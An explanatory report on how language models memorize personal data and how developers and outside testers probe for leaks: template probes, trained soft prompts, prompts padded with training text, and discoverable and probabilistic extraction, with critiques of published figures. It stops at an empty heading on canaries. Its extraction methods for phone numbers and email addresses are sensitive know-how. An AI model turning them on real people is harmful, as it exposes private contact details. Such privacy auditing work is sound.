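# How developers test their own language models for leaks of personal data, and how far those tests can be trusted

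## What is a leak of personal data from a language model, and who can test for one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, which includes names, addresses, phone numbers and other details about people who never dealt with the developer. Some of these details can reappear in a model's responses. Developers test their own models for this, and researchers, regulators and the people concerned also have reasons to test.

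Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. Most technical papers use a narrower term, personally identifiable information (PII), for items such as an email address that point to one individual. A leak is an output that gives a true item of personal data to someone who did not supply it. A test must therefore check that the item is true and that it was not already in the prompt.

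### How a model comes to reproduce its training text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that follows and computes the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) would have made the right token more probable. The program then shifts each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to the next passage.

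When someone uses the finished model, as Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explain, the system turns the prompt into arrays of numbers and calculates which words are likely to follow. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

P(response) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … and so on to the last token.

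If a model generates a ten-digit phone number one digit per token and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the full number has a probability of about 35 percent. If the model has no information about the number and gives each digit 0.1, the probability is one in ten billion. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the number on one attempt and something else on the next.

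Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text because it was trained on that text. A model can predict an ordinary sentence fairly well from grammar and common knowledge, but it can predict the last digits of a phone number well only if it has been exposed to that number.

Language models are much more likely to leak personal data that appears many times in their training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted seven small open models whose training data included the Enron emails, a collection of over 500,000 messages belonging to 150 people at the energy company Enron that became public after an investigation (*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, 2026). Across 315,000 outputs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 of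 the 4,422 that occurred fifty times or more. The rate barely changed between 1 and 13 occurrences, then rose steeply. An address in an email signature can easily occur more than 13 times, because every reply copies it.

Those observations are of text that happened to repeat, whereas *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled test. It planted made-up biographies in training data, inserting a randomly assigned number of copies of each, up to 256. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the texts less strongly than one trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. It also depends on timing. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had lost them by the end, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than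 texts spread evenly. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, point out that this is a concern for fine-tuning, a round of training that often uses a company's own records, because it comes last.

Larger models memorize more. Among the models that Makhlouf and colleagues could compare directly, one with 160 million weights produced 6 real addresses per run of 5,000 prompts and one with 1.4 billion produced 263. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reported that each tenfold increase in model size adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that an attacker can extract (a log-linear relationship). It reported the same relationship for the number of copies and the length of the prompt, though the pattern for copies was less regular in other model families. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with a billion weights needed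 about 64 exposures to long passages before it could recite them to any substantial degree, and larger models needed fewer. These figures don't apply directly to commercial models, which are much larger but also train on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3), because the two differences have opposite effects on memorization.

It is less clear whether models are especially prone to memorizing distinctive strings. King and Saade write that models may be more likely to memorize uncommon data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a law that suggests the opposite: simpler, more predictable text is easier to memorize. Feldman makes a theoretical argument, summarized in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), that when training data contains many rare cases, a model must memorize some of them to perform well.

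The evidence is mixed on whether models memorize phone numbers less readily than email addresses. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave a model of 6.9 billion weights the text that preceded 483 real contact items in its training data. The model completed 13.6 percent of them exactly, including about 20 percent of the email addresses but only about 3 percent of the phone numbers in the usual US format. In the Enron test, however, phone numbers that occurred 46 times or more were reproduced at a rate of 26 percent, nearly the same as heavily repeated email addresses. Much of the gap may come from how often people repeat each kind of item, rather than from digits being harder to memorize.

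### Where the personal data comes from

Most of the personal data in training sets comes from the public web. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, a widely used open training dataset, contains about 12.6 million email addresses and about 280,000 US and Canadian phone numbers. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists public records, social media and stolen data posted on public sites as sources. Developers also license text from other companies, and King and Saade name data brokers as another source.

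Cleaning a training set removes only some of the personal data in it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a web-scraped collection of captioned images whose curators had taken steps to protect privacy. They still found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The collection is used to train image models more than chatbots, but its curators drew it from Common Crawl, a web archive that is also a source for many text collections.

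Users' own chats are a newer source of personal data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the finding rests on a notice in its chatbot's interface, because its written policies did not cover the subject. Anthropic had trained on chats only if the user opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to training on them by default. The companies generally did not train on business customers' data.

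Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training on them. King and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may do the same without disclosing it, and a study of policies cannot show whether they do. People other than users are also at risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a neighbor may give it the neighbor's name, address and alleged misdeeds.

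### Four outputs that look alike

Suppose Marta Oldenkamp, an invented person, is an accountant and the elected mayor of a small town. Her private mobile number once appeared at the bottom of a choir newsletter, which dozens of websites copied. A user asks how to reach her, and the model gives the number. This is a leak by memorization, the kind that most tests look for.

Now suppose the user pastes in some posts that Oldenkamp wrote under a pseudonym and asks where the writer lives. The posts mention a tram line and a local festival, and the model names the right town. The model has leaked a true fact by inference, which it can do even if no training document contains the answer. Inference can be hard to distinguish from memorization. If Oldenkamp's firm gives everyone an email address of the form first name, dot, last name, a model can produce hers correctly without having copied it. Makhlouf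 and colleagues count such an address as a leak if it appears in the training data, because a real person's contact detail is exposed either way.

A third user asks for her number, and the model invents ten plausible digits with the right area code. The user cannot tell that the number isn't hers. Models often invent numbers this way. In one setting of the Enron test, a model produced an average of 939 distinct strings per run that looked like phone numbers, and only 15 matched a number from the Enron emails in its training data. The true count of leaked numbers may be somewhat higher, because the check covered only Enron numbers, but a tester who counted every well-formed number would have greatly overstated the leakage.

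An invented detail about a person is not a leak, but it can still harm them. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a German journalist whom a chatbot falsely linked to crimes he had reported on from court, because his name appeared so often alongside them.

Finally, a user asks who the mayor is, and the model gives Oldenkamp's name. The name is personal data and it is correct, so by the wording of the definition this is also a leak, even though it is an ordinary use of a chatbot. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar difficulty with an emergency clinic's phone number, which has the same form as a private number but which people need to find.

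A test's designer must decide beforehand which items count, and that decision can change the result a lot. Ha and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures and got a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address 58 percent of the time and a consistent home address 54 percent of the time, though consistent answers are not necessarily correct. A celebrity's birthday is often in an encyclopedia, so the birthday result is weak evidence about whether a model would leak the private details of someone like Oldenkamp.

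### Linkability

The harm from a leaked phone number comes mostly from the link between the number and its owner, because the number alone doesn't tell a reader whose it is. Ha and colleagues define a sensitive personal detail as this link between a person and an otherwise generic value, such as a date or a street.

Kim and colleagues give linkability a formal definition. Take everything a tester knows about a person except one item, such as the phone number. The test exposes linkability if

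P(item | the person's other details) > P(item),

that is, if supplying Oldenkamp's name, employer and town makes her true number more probable than it would be with no context. Read strictly, the bar is low. The name of her town points to an area code, and the area code raises the probability of every number in the town, hers included. Subramani and colleagues found that models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole numbers. A convincing test would need to show that Oldenkamp's details favor her number over her neighbors'.

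The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that in June 2025 Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a user a private individual's phone number as the contact for a train company. According to Ars Technica's *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*, Meta told the Guardian that the number was on the man's business website and had the same first five digits as the train company's real helpline. The number was real, but the assistant attributed it to the train company, so a stranger who received it learned nothing about the man.

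He could still expect misdirected calls. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight improper contacts in three months after the two chatbots gave out his number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. Such calls are a nuisance, possibly a serious one, but giving Oldenkamp's number or home address to someone who is looking for her is a different kind of problem.

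### Who can test, and with what

How much a test finds depends on what information the tester already has. Wei and colleagues planted biographies in training data and then tried to extract a missing detail from the trained models. When they supplied most of the other details in a biography, their attacks on the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the missing one with close to 100 percent accuracy, even with only 16 copies of the biography in the data. Accuracy fell sharply when they supplied only the name.

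A tester's access to the model matters as much. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. White-box access also lets a tester read and compute with the model's weights and gradients. Kim and colleagues, whose ProPILE tool builds test prompts from a person's own details, treat data subjects as having black-box access and developers as having white-box access. Researchers and regulators usually have something in between.

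| Tester | Details about people | Access to the model | Training data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Their own, and they know which are true | Black-box | None |
| Outside researcher | Public records, volunteers' details, invented people | Black-box; white-box if the developer publishes the weights | Training data for a few open models; no logs |
| Regulator | Complaints and evidence from data subjects | Black-box; more where the law allows it to demand more | What it can legally require |
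| Developer | Whatever its training data and user records contain | White-box | Both |

The third column covers only the model. A chatbot can also expose personal data that the model was never trained on, through web search, stored memories or connected tools.

A self-audit is a test that a model's developer designs, runs and reports. An external audit is a test by a party independent of the developer. The developer can search its own training data for Oldenkamp's number, count the copies and compute the exact probability that the model will output the number after any given prompt. But it also chooses the prompts, decides what counts as a leak and has a commercial interest in a low figure. An outside researcher doesn't have that interest but, with most commercial models, can't search the training data or inspect the weights, so much of the detailed evidence on memorization comes from small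 open models such as those in the Enron test. Oldenkamp has the least access, but she can recognize her own number, while the developer may find it in an old newsletter and not know whether it is still hers.

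## How do probing prompts work, and how are they tuned to a developer's own model?

A probing prompt is an input that a tester writes to test whether a model will produce a given item of personal data. In ProPILE, Kim and colleagues give data subjects sentence templates to fill in with their own details. They also give developers, who have white-box access, a way to train a prompt that draws out more personal data than the templates do.

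### Filling in a template

Suppose Marta Oldenkamp wants to know whether a model will give out her mobile number. ProPILE puts her other details into a template, a sentence with gaps for them. The filled-in template might give her name and email address, then stop where a phone number would come next. The model continues the text, and ProPILE checks whether the continuation contains her exact number. ProPILE uses K templates and sends each one N times because responses can vary.

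An older method is to prompt a model with only a person's name. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Huang and colleagues (2022). Kim and colleagues added more of the person's details, and found about five times as many email addresses when the prompt contained a phone number as well as a name.

They tried the method on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights. Their software searched the Pile for documents that contained a name, a phone number, an email address and a postal address together, and they collected 10,000 such sets. The sets contain some errors, such as a hotel listed as a person. They generated responses with beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They found more items when they used more templates. Because beam search normally gives the same result every time, the experiment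 didn't measure what repeated attempts would add.

The model produced 0.29 percent of the email addresses in full, but got the part before the @ sign right for 9.05 percent of people. That part often repeats the owner's name, which was in the prompt, so the model could have inferred many of the correct answers from the name.

A name reveals much less about a phone number. *Appendix for ProPILE* (2023) reports that the model got the area code right for 17.68 percent of people, the first seven digits for 1.12 percent, the first eight for 0.48 percent and the first nine for 0.12 percent. Among people whose first seven digits it got right, the model also got the eighth right about 43 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing. It therefore had some information beyond the opening digits, though some of this may have concerned a firm's block of numbers rather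 than one person's line.

The tester also decides how closely a response must match the real data to count as a leak. garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, now includes probes modeled on ProPILE's. These probes supply a name alone or a name with one or two other details. By default, garak accepts partial matches with a similarity of at least 0.7. Depending on how it computes similarity, a ten-digit number with three wrong digits could pass. Judging by OPT-1.3B's results, such a rule could multiply the count of "leaked" numbers many times. The program's documentation warns that a model can produce a plausible item by coincidence, and that confirming memorization requires verified training data.

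Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stranger could enter someone else's details into ProPILE. If the stranger got back a ten-digit phone number, they could check it by calling. Kim and colleagues suggest that ProPILE should make users sign in and accept only details from their verified profiles.

### Likelihoods and the measure γ<k

If a model's interface shows token probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of an exact match without generating responses until one appears. The item's likelihood, P(item | other details), is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

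This likelihood can reveal leaks that are too rare for a few samples to catch but that matter when many people use a model. In Kim and colleagues' example, an item has a likelihood of 0.01 percent and 10,000 users each try for it ten times, which makes 100,000 attempts and about 10 disclosures. (Their main text gives 100, but the calculation in their footnote correctly gives 10.) Each likelihood covers only one way of writing the item, so the chance of leaking a phone number that can be written with hyphens or with spaces is the sum of the two likelihoods.

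A likelihood means little without a comparison. For each person, Kim and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and also computed the likelihood of an item of the same kind that belonged to a randomly chosen other person. They treated the model as revealing a link if

P(her number | her details) > P(a random person's number | her details).

On average, the true item was more likely for all five kinds of data the researchers tested. The difference was statistically significant for phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses and family relationships, but not for universities. The university data may be at fault, because they paired people with universities named in the same document, and those people may not have studied or worked there.

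This comparison has the same weakness as the definition of linkability. The right area code is enough to favor Oldenkamp's number over a random person's, and her name in an email address is enough to favor it over an address containing someone else's name. A stricter test would compare her address with one that has the same name at a different firm.

To summarize the results for many people, Kim and colleagues define a measure:

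γ<k = (number of people whose item has a likelihood above 1/k) ÷ (number of people tested)

If γ<100 is 0.01, then 1 percent of the people have an item with a likelihood above 1/100. Kim and colleagues describe such items as likely to come out within 100 queries, which is roughly right. At a likelihood of exactly 1/100, the probability that 100 independent queries all miss the item is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the probability that at least one reveals it is about 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 299 queries. A person whose item has a likelihood of 1/10 counts the same in γ<100, although 100 queries would almost certainly reveal it.

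### Training a soft prompt

Template probing can test only wording that someone has thought of. A soft prompt doesn't have that limit. Inside the model, every token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors that the tester places before the vectors of the ordinary prompt, and these need not correspond to any words. Training one takes five steps:

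1. The developer selects some people from its training data and builds a template prompt for each, leaving out the phone number.
2. It converts each prompt into vectors and places the soft prompt in front. Kim and colleagues used 20 vectors, which started out as copies of the vector for the word "phone".
3. The model processes the whole sequence, and the training program computes the probability of the person's true number.
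4. As in ordinary training, the program uses the gradient to make the true number more probable, but it adjusts only the soft prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many passes through the selected people, the developer places the finished soft prompt before the prompts of other people and counts the matches.

The training program minimizes a quantity called the loss:

loss = average over the selected people of −log P(true item | soft prompt, template prompt)

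With natural logarithms, a likelihood of 1 gives a loss of 0, a likelihood of 1/10 gives 2.3 and a likelihood of 1/100 gives 4.6. A tenfold increase in likelihood lowers the loss by 2.3, whether the item goes from 1/10 to 1 or from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss without making any item likely enough to appear.

The fifth step is essential because 20 vectors contain thousands of adjustable numbers, enough to store some details of the people in the training sample. If the developer counted matches for those same people, the matches could come from what the soft prompt had learned rather than what the model had memorized. *CoSPED* (2025), which applies soft prompts to training passages in general, also tests on passages that the soft prompt was not trained on.

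### How large is the gain?

Kim and colleagues trained a soft prompt on 128 people and tested it on the phone numbers of 10,000 others. They report that exact matches rose from 0.0047 percent with five templates to 1.3 percent with the soft prompt and a single template. A soft prompt trained on 16 people reached 0.12 percent.

The reported starting rate of 0.0047 percent can't be right, because 0.0047 percent of 10,000 people is less than one person. That makes the 277-fold gain implied by the rise to 1.3 percent unreliable. In their table on reusing soft prompts, Kim and colleagues list 5 matches for the same model with one template and no tuning. If that count is out of the same 10,000 people, the rate is 0.05 percent, and five templates should find at least 5 matches. They should also find fewer than 12, because Kim and colleagues say tuning on 16 examples gave a higher rate, 0.12 percent.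 The true starting count is therefore probably 5 to 11 matches.

The paper also gives two figures for the result with 128 training examples, 1.3 percent and 1.50 percent (130 and 150 matches), though this conflict is smaller. Combining these figures gives a gain of between 11-fold and 30-fold, which is still large but at most about a tenth of what the published percentages imply.

Kim and colleagues may have slightly understated the benefit of tuning, because they ran the tuned probe with greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step and usually finds less than beam search. However, they trained the soft prompt for 700 passes and kept the version with the best exact-match score, without specifying whose numbers they used to choose it. If they used the same 10,000 people, the final figure is partly inflated by luck, because it is the best of many results.

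People who share an office number could inflate the matches too. Suppose a firm's main number belongs to 3 of the 128 people in the training sample and 40 of the 10,000 in the test. A soft prompt that had learned to favor that number could score 40 matches, even if the model had memorized nothing about those 40 people. Kim and colleagues do not describe removing people who share a number, and the hotel among their "people" suggests that the data included business contacts. Duplicates are another possible problem, because the same person could have appeared in both the training sample and the test. Meta's *OPT* (2022) reports that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents".

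Nakka and colleagues found a similar problem with email addresses. A widely used test set of 3,333 people from the Enron emails had only 404 email domains (the part after the @ sign), and the 30 most common domains covered about 45 percent of the people. Once a probe has learned a domain, the rest of the address is often easy to guess. Nakka and colleagues therefore kept only one person per domain in their own email tests.

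Kim and colleagues' rates may also be too low. They treat the Pile as part of OPT's training data, but Meta used only some of it. *Dolma* (2024) lists the eight parts that Meta kept, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and US patent documents but not the Enron emails. If some of the 10,000 people came from parts that Meta left out, OPT may never have trained on their details, and the match rate among people in its training data would be higher than the reported one.

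Nakka and colleagues at Huawei tested soft prompts on two other open models, using 436 people's phone numbers from the Enron emails. On GPT-J (6 billion weights), the best single query with a plain template found one person's number (0.2 percent), and the best with a soft prompt found seven (1.6 percent). On Pythia (6.9 billion weights), the best template query also found one, and the best soft prompt query found eight (1.8 percent). Nakka and colleagues reported the best result among 20 training passes, and their one-person-per-domain rule did not cover phone numbers. Their experiments support the claim that tuning finds more than a plain template, but there were too few matches to establish how much more.

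Soft prompts are also sensitive to their starting values. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, starting from the word "phone" worked well, while starting from random vectors or from the average of the model's whole vocabulary did not increase leakage. Nakka and colleagues started theirs from sentences. Random sentences did better on average than relevant instructions for three of their four templates, and the best result came from a string of unrelated words, which they could not explain.

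### Reusing a soft prompt on another model

If a soft prompt trained on one model worked on others, a data subject could use it without access to any weights. Different models generally use vectors of different lengths, so Kim and colleagues could not copy the soft prompt directly to another model. They replaced each of its vectors with the nearest real token, converted the tokens to text and placed that text before the usual prompt.

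| Model tested | Average likelihood, template alone | Average likelihood, with converted soft prompt | Increase | Exact matches, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 1.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 times as published (about 10 by these likelihoods) | 0 and 0 |
| OPT-1.3B (the model it was trained on) | 6.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 times | 5 and 3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.39 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 times | 14 and 15 |

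Kim and colleagues take the higher likelihoods as a sign that transfer is possible, but exact matches barely changed. For OPT-1.3B, the average likelihood rose 57-fold, but only from about 1 in 16 million to 1 in 290,000.

The search found 5 matches before tuning, despite the low average likelihood, because it returns the most probable text it can find, even if that text is improbable. If the figure is an ordinary average over 10,000 people, the likelihoods for all of them add up to about 0.0006, so none of the five matched numbers could have had a likelihood above that. Someone using a chatbot that samples from the full range of tokens would therefore need more than 1,600 attempts on average to see even the most exposed of the five.

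The soft prompt produced at least 130 matches on OPT-1.3B when inserted as vectors, but 3 when entered as text. Almost all of the gain depended on inserting vectors directly, which someone with only a chat window cannot do.

### Probes since 2024

Later research has found ways to extract more personal data from a model with ordinary text prompts. *PII-Compass* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) started with six handwritten templates, each of which extracted about 0.15 percent or less of 1,952 people's phone numbers from GPT-J. Having OpenAI's GPT-4 write 128 more templates hardly helped. The best of them extracted 0.2 percent of the numbers, and all 128 together extracted 0.92 percent.

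The researchers recovered more numbers when they put a passage of training text about a different person before the template. With the best passage and one query per person, they recovered 0.92 percent of the numbers. Trying 128 passages raised this to 3.9 percent, and using 2,308 queries per person raised it to 6.86 percent, or about one person in 15. They say the added passage helps because it makes the prompt resemble the text in which the numbers originally appeared. The method needs only black-box access to the model, but the tester must have some of its training data.

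*PII-Scope*, by the same team, compares several kinds of probe on GPT-J. The table gives the share of people whose item each probe found with the best single query, and the share whose item it found at least once in many queries.

| Probe | What the tester needs | Queries per person | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a name | The person's name | 256 | 2.6%, then 14.0% | 0.2%, then 0.5% |
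| Template plus examples of other people's details | Also, details of up to 64 other people | 440 | 8.1%, then 23.4% | 1.1%, then 1.8% |
| Soft prompt | Also, the model's weights | 164 | 8.1%, then 21.7% | 1.6%, then 4.1% |
| Template plus training text about someone else | Name and training text, but no weights | 768 | 8.8%, then 28.9% | 1.6%, then 8.2% |

Nakka and colleagues conclude that tests with a single query underestimate leakage by a factor of up to 5.4. That figure is somewhat exaggerated because it compares 14.0 percent with 2.6 percent, but the best template found 3.9 percent of email addresses when the model always chose its most probable token. Compared with 3.9 percent, the gain is about 3.6-fold.

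A match found by making many queries also means less than a match from a single query. The developer can recognize the match because it has the correct answer in its training data, but a stranger would still have to pick the true item out of hundreds of candidates.

White-box access mattered less than the ProPILE results suggested. For email addresses, a text prompt with a few examples did as well as a soft prompt. For phone numbers, the soft prompt did better than the examples, but a template with added training text found twice as many numbers, using more queries. The evidence from Pythia is clearer because the added text did better there even with one query per person, at 5.7 percent against 1.8 percent for the soft prompt.

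The soft prompt had to be trained on real personal details to outperform a plain template. When Nakka and colleagues trained one on invented names and addresses, it did no better than the template. When they added each newly found email address to the training sample and retrained, the soft prompts' average success rate rose from between 4 and 7 percent to between 8 and 11 percent over ten rounds.

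*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes other advances. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that access to a developer's fine-tuning service can increase leakage of details memorized in earlier training. Cheng and colleagues (2025) improved the method of putting examples in the prompt. Marchyok and colleagues (2026) identified patterns in a model's internal calculations that increase leakage when amplified, but a tester needs white-box access to amplify them.

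Toolkits now make some of these tests easier to run. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) combines test data, connections to models, attacks, defenses and scoring methods in one Python package. A user can choose one of each and run a test with a few lines of code, either on an open model or on one available only through a company's interface, such as GPT-4. The package's extraction tests need about as much memory and computing time as ordinary use of the model. They rely mainly on replaying the text that came before an item in the training data, a method called discoverable extraction.

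Li and colleagues also ran a control that ProPILE lacked. They tried to extract invented email addresses, in the same format as the Enron ones, from models that had not been trained on them. The success rate was zero in most cases, so the real addresses they recovered were probably memorized, not inferred. A test that makes hundreds of queries per person needs the same control with the same number of queries, because each query is another chance to guess correctly. Li and colleagues add that their findings hold only for existing attacks and that future attacks may produce different results.

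The OPT, GPT-J and Pythia experiments all used base models, which only continue the text they are given. Commercial chatbots are further trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so the percentages do not apply to them.

### What tuning changes in a self-audit

A probe can establish only a minimum for how badly a model leaks. If one prompt gives Oldenkamp's number a likelihood of 1/100, the model's worst case is at least that bad, and an untried prompt may produce a higher likelihood. Kim and colleagues propose using soft prompts to find a higher, more informative minimum, but even a tuned prompt can't establish a maximum.

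A developer is in the best position to raise that minimum, because it can train a soft prompt and add real training text to its templates. In Nakka and colleagues' experiments, the training text was at least as useful as access to the weights. An outsider testing a commercial model will therefore probably measure a lower leak rate than the developer could.

Developers must retune a soft prompt for every model, because one that works on one version may do little on the next. A developer that reused an old prompt could measure less leakage because the prompt no longer worked, and wrongly conclude that the new model leaked less.

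The developer also decides how much effort to put into the test. A developer testing GPT-J could have reported that 0.2 percent of phone numbers leak, based on one query per person with a name and a template, or 8.2 percent for the same people, based on 768 queries per person with added training text. Both figures are accurate, but a reader could not interpret either without knowing the prompts, the number of queries and the rule for counting a match. Knowing that the developer tuned its probes would not be enough, because a developer that used either of the two starting points that failed for Kim and colleagues could truthfully say that tuning revealed nothing more.

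Weak probes can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Nakka and colleagues compared two copies of Meta's LLaMA-7B, one fine-tuned on the Enron emails and the other on a version with personal details removed by software. With a single template query, removing the details appeared to cut email address leakage by about two-thirds, from 10.7 to 3.5 percent. With 256 queries per person, the cut was only 43 percent, from 30.2 to 17.2 percent.

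## How do developers test for leaks with their own training data?

A developer that has its training data can give the model the text that came just before Marta Oldenkamp's number in the choir newsletter and check whether the number follows. This method, called discoverable extraction, spares the developer from guessing which prompt might draw the number out. The developer can also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the data before training and look for them afterwards. A third method, membership inference, checks whether the model predicts a document from its training data unusually well.

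### Discoverable extraction

The usual test has four steps:

1. The developer draws a large random sample of passages from its training data. Google used about a million for *VaultGemma* (2025), its report on an open model, and spread them evenly across its sources.
2. It gives the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, called the prefix.
3. The model generates the next 50 tokens, normally by greedy search.
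4. The developer compares these with the 50 tokens that followed in the training data, called the suffix. If all 50 agree, the passage is an exact match. If the two differ by an edit distance of no more than 10 percent, it is a near match. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

The memorization rate is the number of matches divided by the number of passages tested. Google's model had 13 trillion tokens of training data, so a million passages of 100 tokens cover about one token in 130,000. A sample this size can give a good estimate of the average rate, but it will miss most individual people's details.

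The developer runs detection software over the matches to find out how many contain personal data. Simple pattern rules can find email addresses and phone numbers. Names have no fixed form, so *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) combined pattern rules, a language model and manual checks to label personal details in German hospital records.

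A scan that covers only the matches can go wrong in two ways. Some models, including Google's, use a separate token for every digit, so if the developer measures edit distance in tokens, a near match can have five of the ten digits in a phone number wrong. If the model gets Oldenkamp's number right but gets six other tokens wrong, the passage doesn't count as a match and the scan misses the number. To measure leaks of personal data, a developer has to compare the item itself as well as the passage around it.

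### Extraction over many attempts

Greedy search produces only one continuation of each passage, so it can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia continued correctly for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy search took another one and never returned to the original text. When the model instead picked each token at random from its 40 most probable, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix.

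They therefore ask how many attempts an extraction takes. If p_z is the probability of the correct suffix on one attempt, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. To succeed with probability p, a tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − p_z)

When p_z is 16.2 percent, 4 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 14 give more than 90 percent. The developer doesn't have to make these attempts, because it can calculate p_z from the token probabilities in a single run, which takes no more computation than the ordinary test. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't generate text from left to right.

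A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3 percent of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails under greedy search. With enough attempts, the rate leveled off at 9.04 percent. The choice of method can also change which model appears to leak more. Under greedy search, Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model trained on the Pile, but it leaked less when Hayes and colleagues counted repeated attempts.

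The greedy rate can also overstate what a user would see in a few attempts. If a passage counts as leaked only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, it takes about 17 attempts per passage for the 2.8-billion-weight model's leak rate to reach the greedy rate. Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave developers to choose the number of attempts (n) and the minimum chance (p), because a small chance of a leak is harmless for a stock phrase but may not be for a phone number.

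To check whether matches could occur by luck, the researchers tried to extract 10,000 emails from a spam-detection dataset that they treated as absent from the training data. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3 percent of these emails had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. Differences in style between the two collections could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because it is more than tenfold.

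### The same test on fine-tuned models

Szep and colleagues tested directly for leaks of personal details, mainly names. They fine-tuned open models on synthetic financial documents, pathology reports and 26,306 hospital discharge summaries. The models' tasks, such as drafting a follow-up plan for a patient, never required them to output a name. In the "true-prefix" test, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and let it generate up to 25 more. For each prefix, they did this once with greedy search and 32 times with random sampling.

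On the discharge summaries, greedy search recovered one name from a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights, while sampling recovered 71 occurrences of 46 different names. Before fine-tuning, when the model had not trained on these private records, it produced 82 occurrences of 37 names. Many of the 71 are therefore probably guesses at common names, or names that the model could work out from the prefix, so the difference between greedy search and sampling is not strong evidence that a single attempt misses most leaks.

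The same problem affects Szep and colleagues' test of different instructions. When they told the fine-tuned model that it was performing a data recovery task, and counted a match with any name in the dataset, matches rose from 1,604 to 46,186. But the model had produced 45,637 matches with that instruction before fine-tuning, so the increase provides very little evidence of what it memorized from the records. They nonetheless conclude that the plain true-prefix test gives only a lower bound on memorization.

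They also found that the number of times a name occurred in the discharge summaries was a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24 percent of the variation (R² = 0.237). They suggest that context and usefulness for the task matter more. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger.

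This appears to conflict with the Enron results of Makhlouf and colleagues, in which heavily repeated addresses leaked far more often. The new evidence is fairly weak. It comes from one training run. The researchers also supplied the first letter of each name and counted matches with any name in the dataset, so the counts mix memorized names with guesses. R² measures how well a straight line fits, whereas leakage in the Enron test stayed nearly flat before rising steeply.

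Leakage also varied by language. On the synthetic financial documents, which covered seven languages, extraction rates were 3 to 4 percentage points higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish, with Dutch and French in between. (According to the paper's text, Dutch did not differ significantly from either group, but its table shows a significant gap of 2.4 points between Dutch and Swedish.) The pattern held across three training runs. But the synthetic data repeats placeholder names such as "John Doe", which a model can easily guess, so some of the difference may come from how the documents were generated. Developers still can't assume that a rate measured in one language holds for the others.

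### Canaries and exposure

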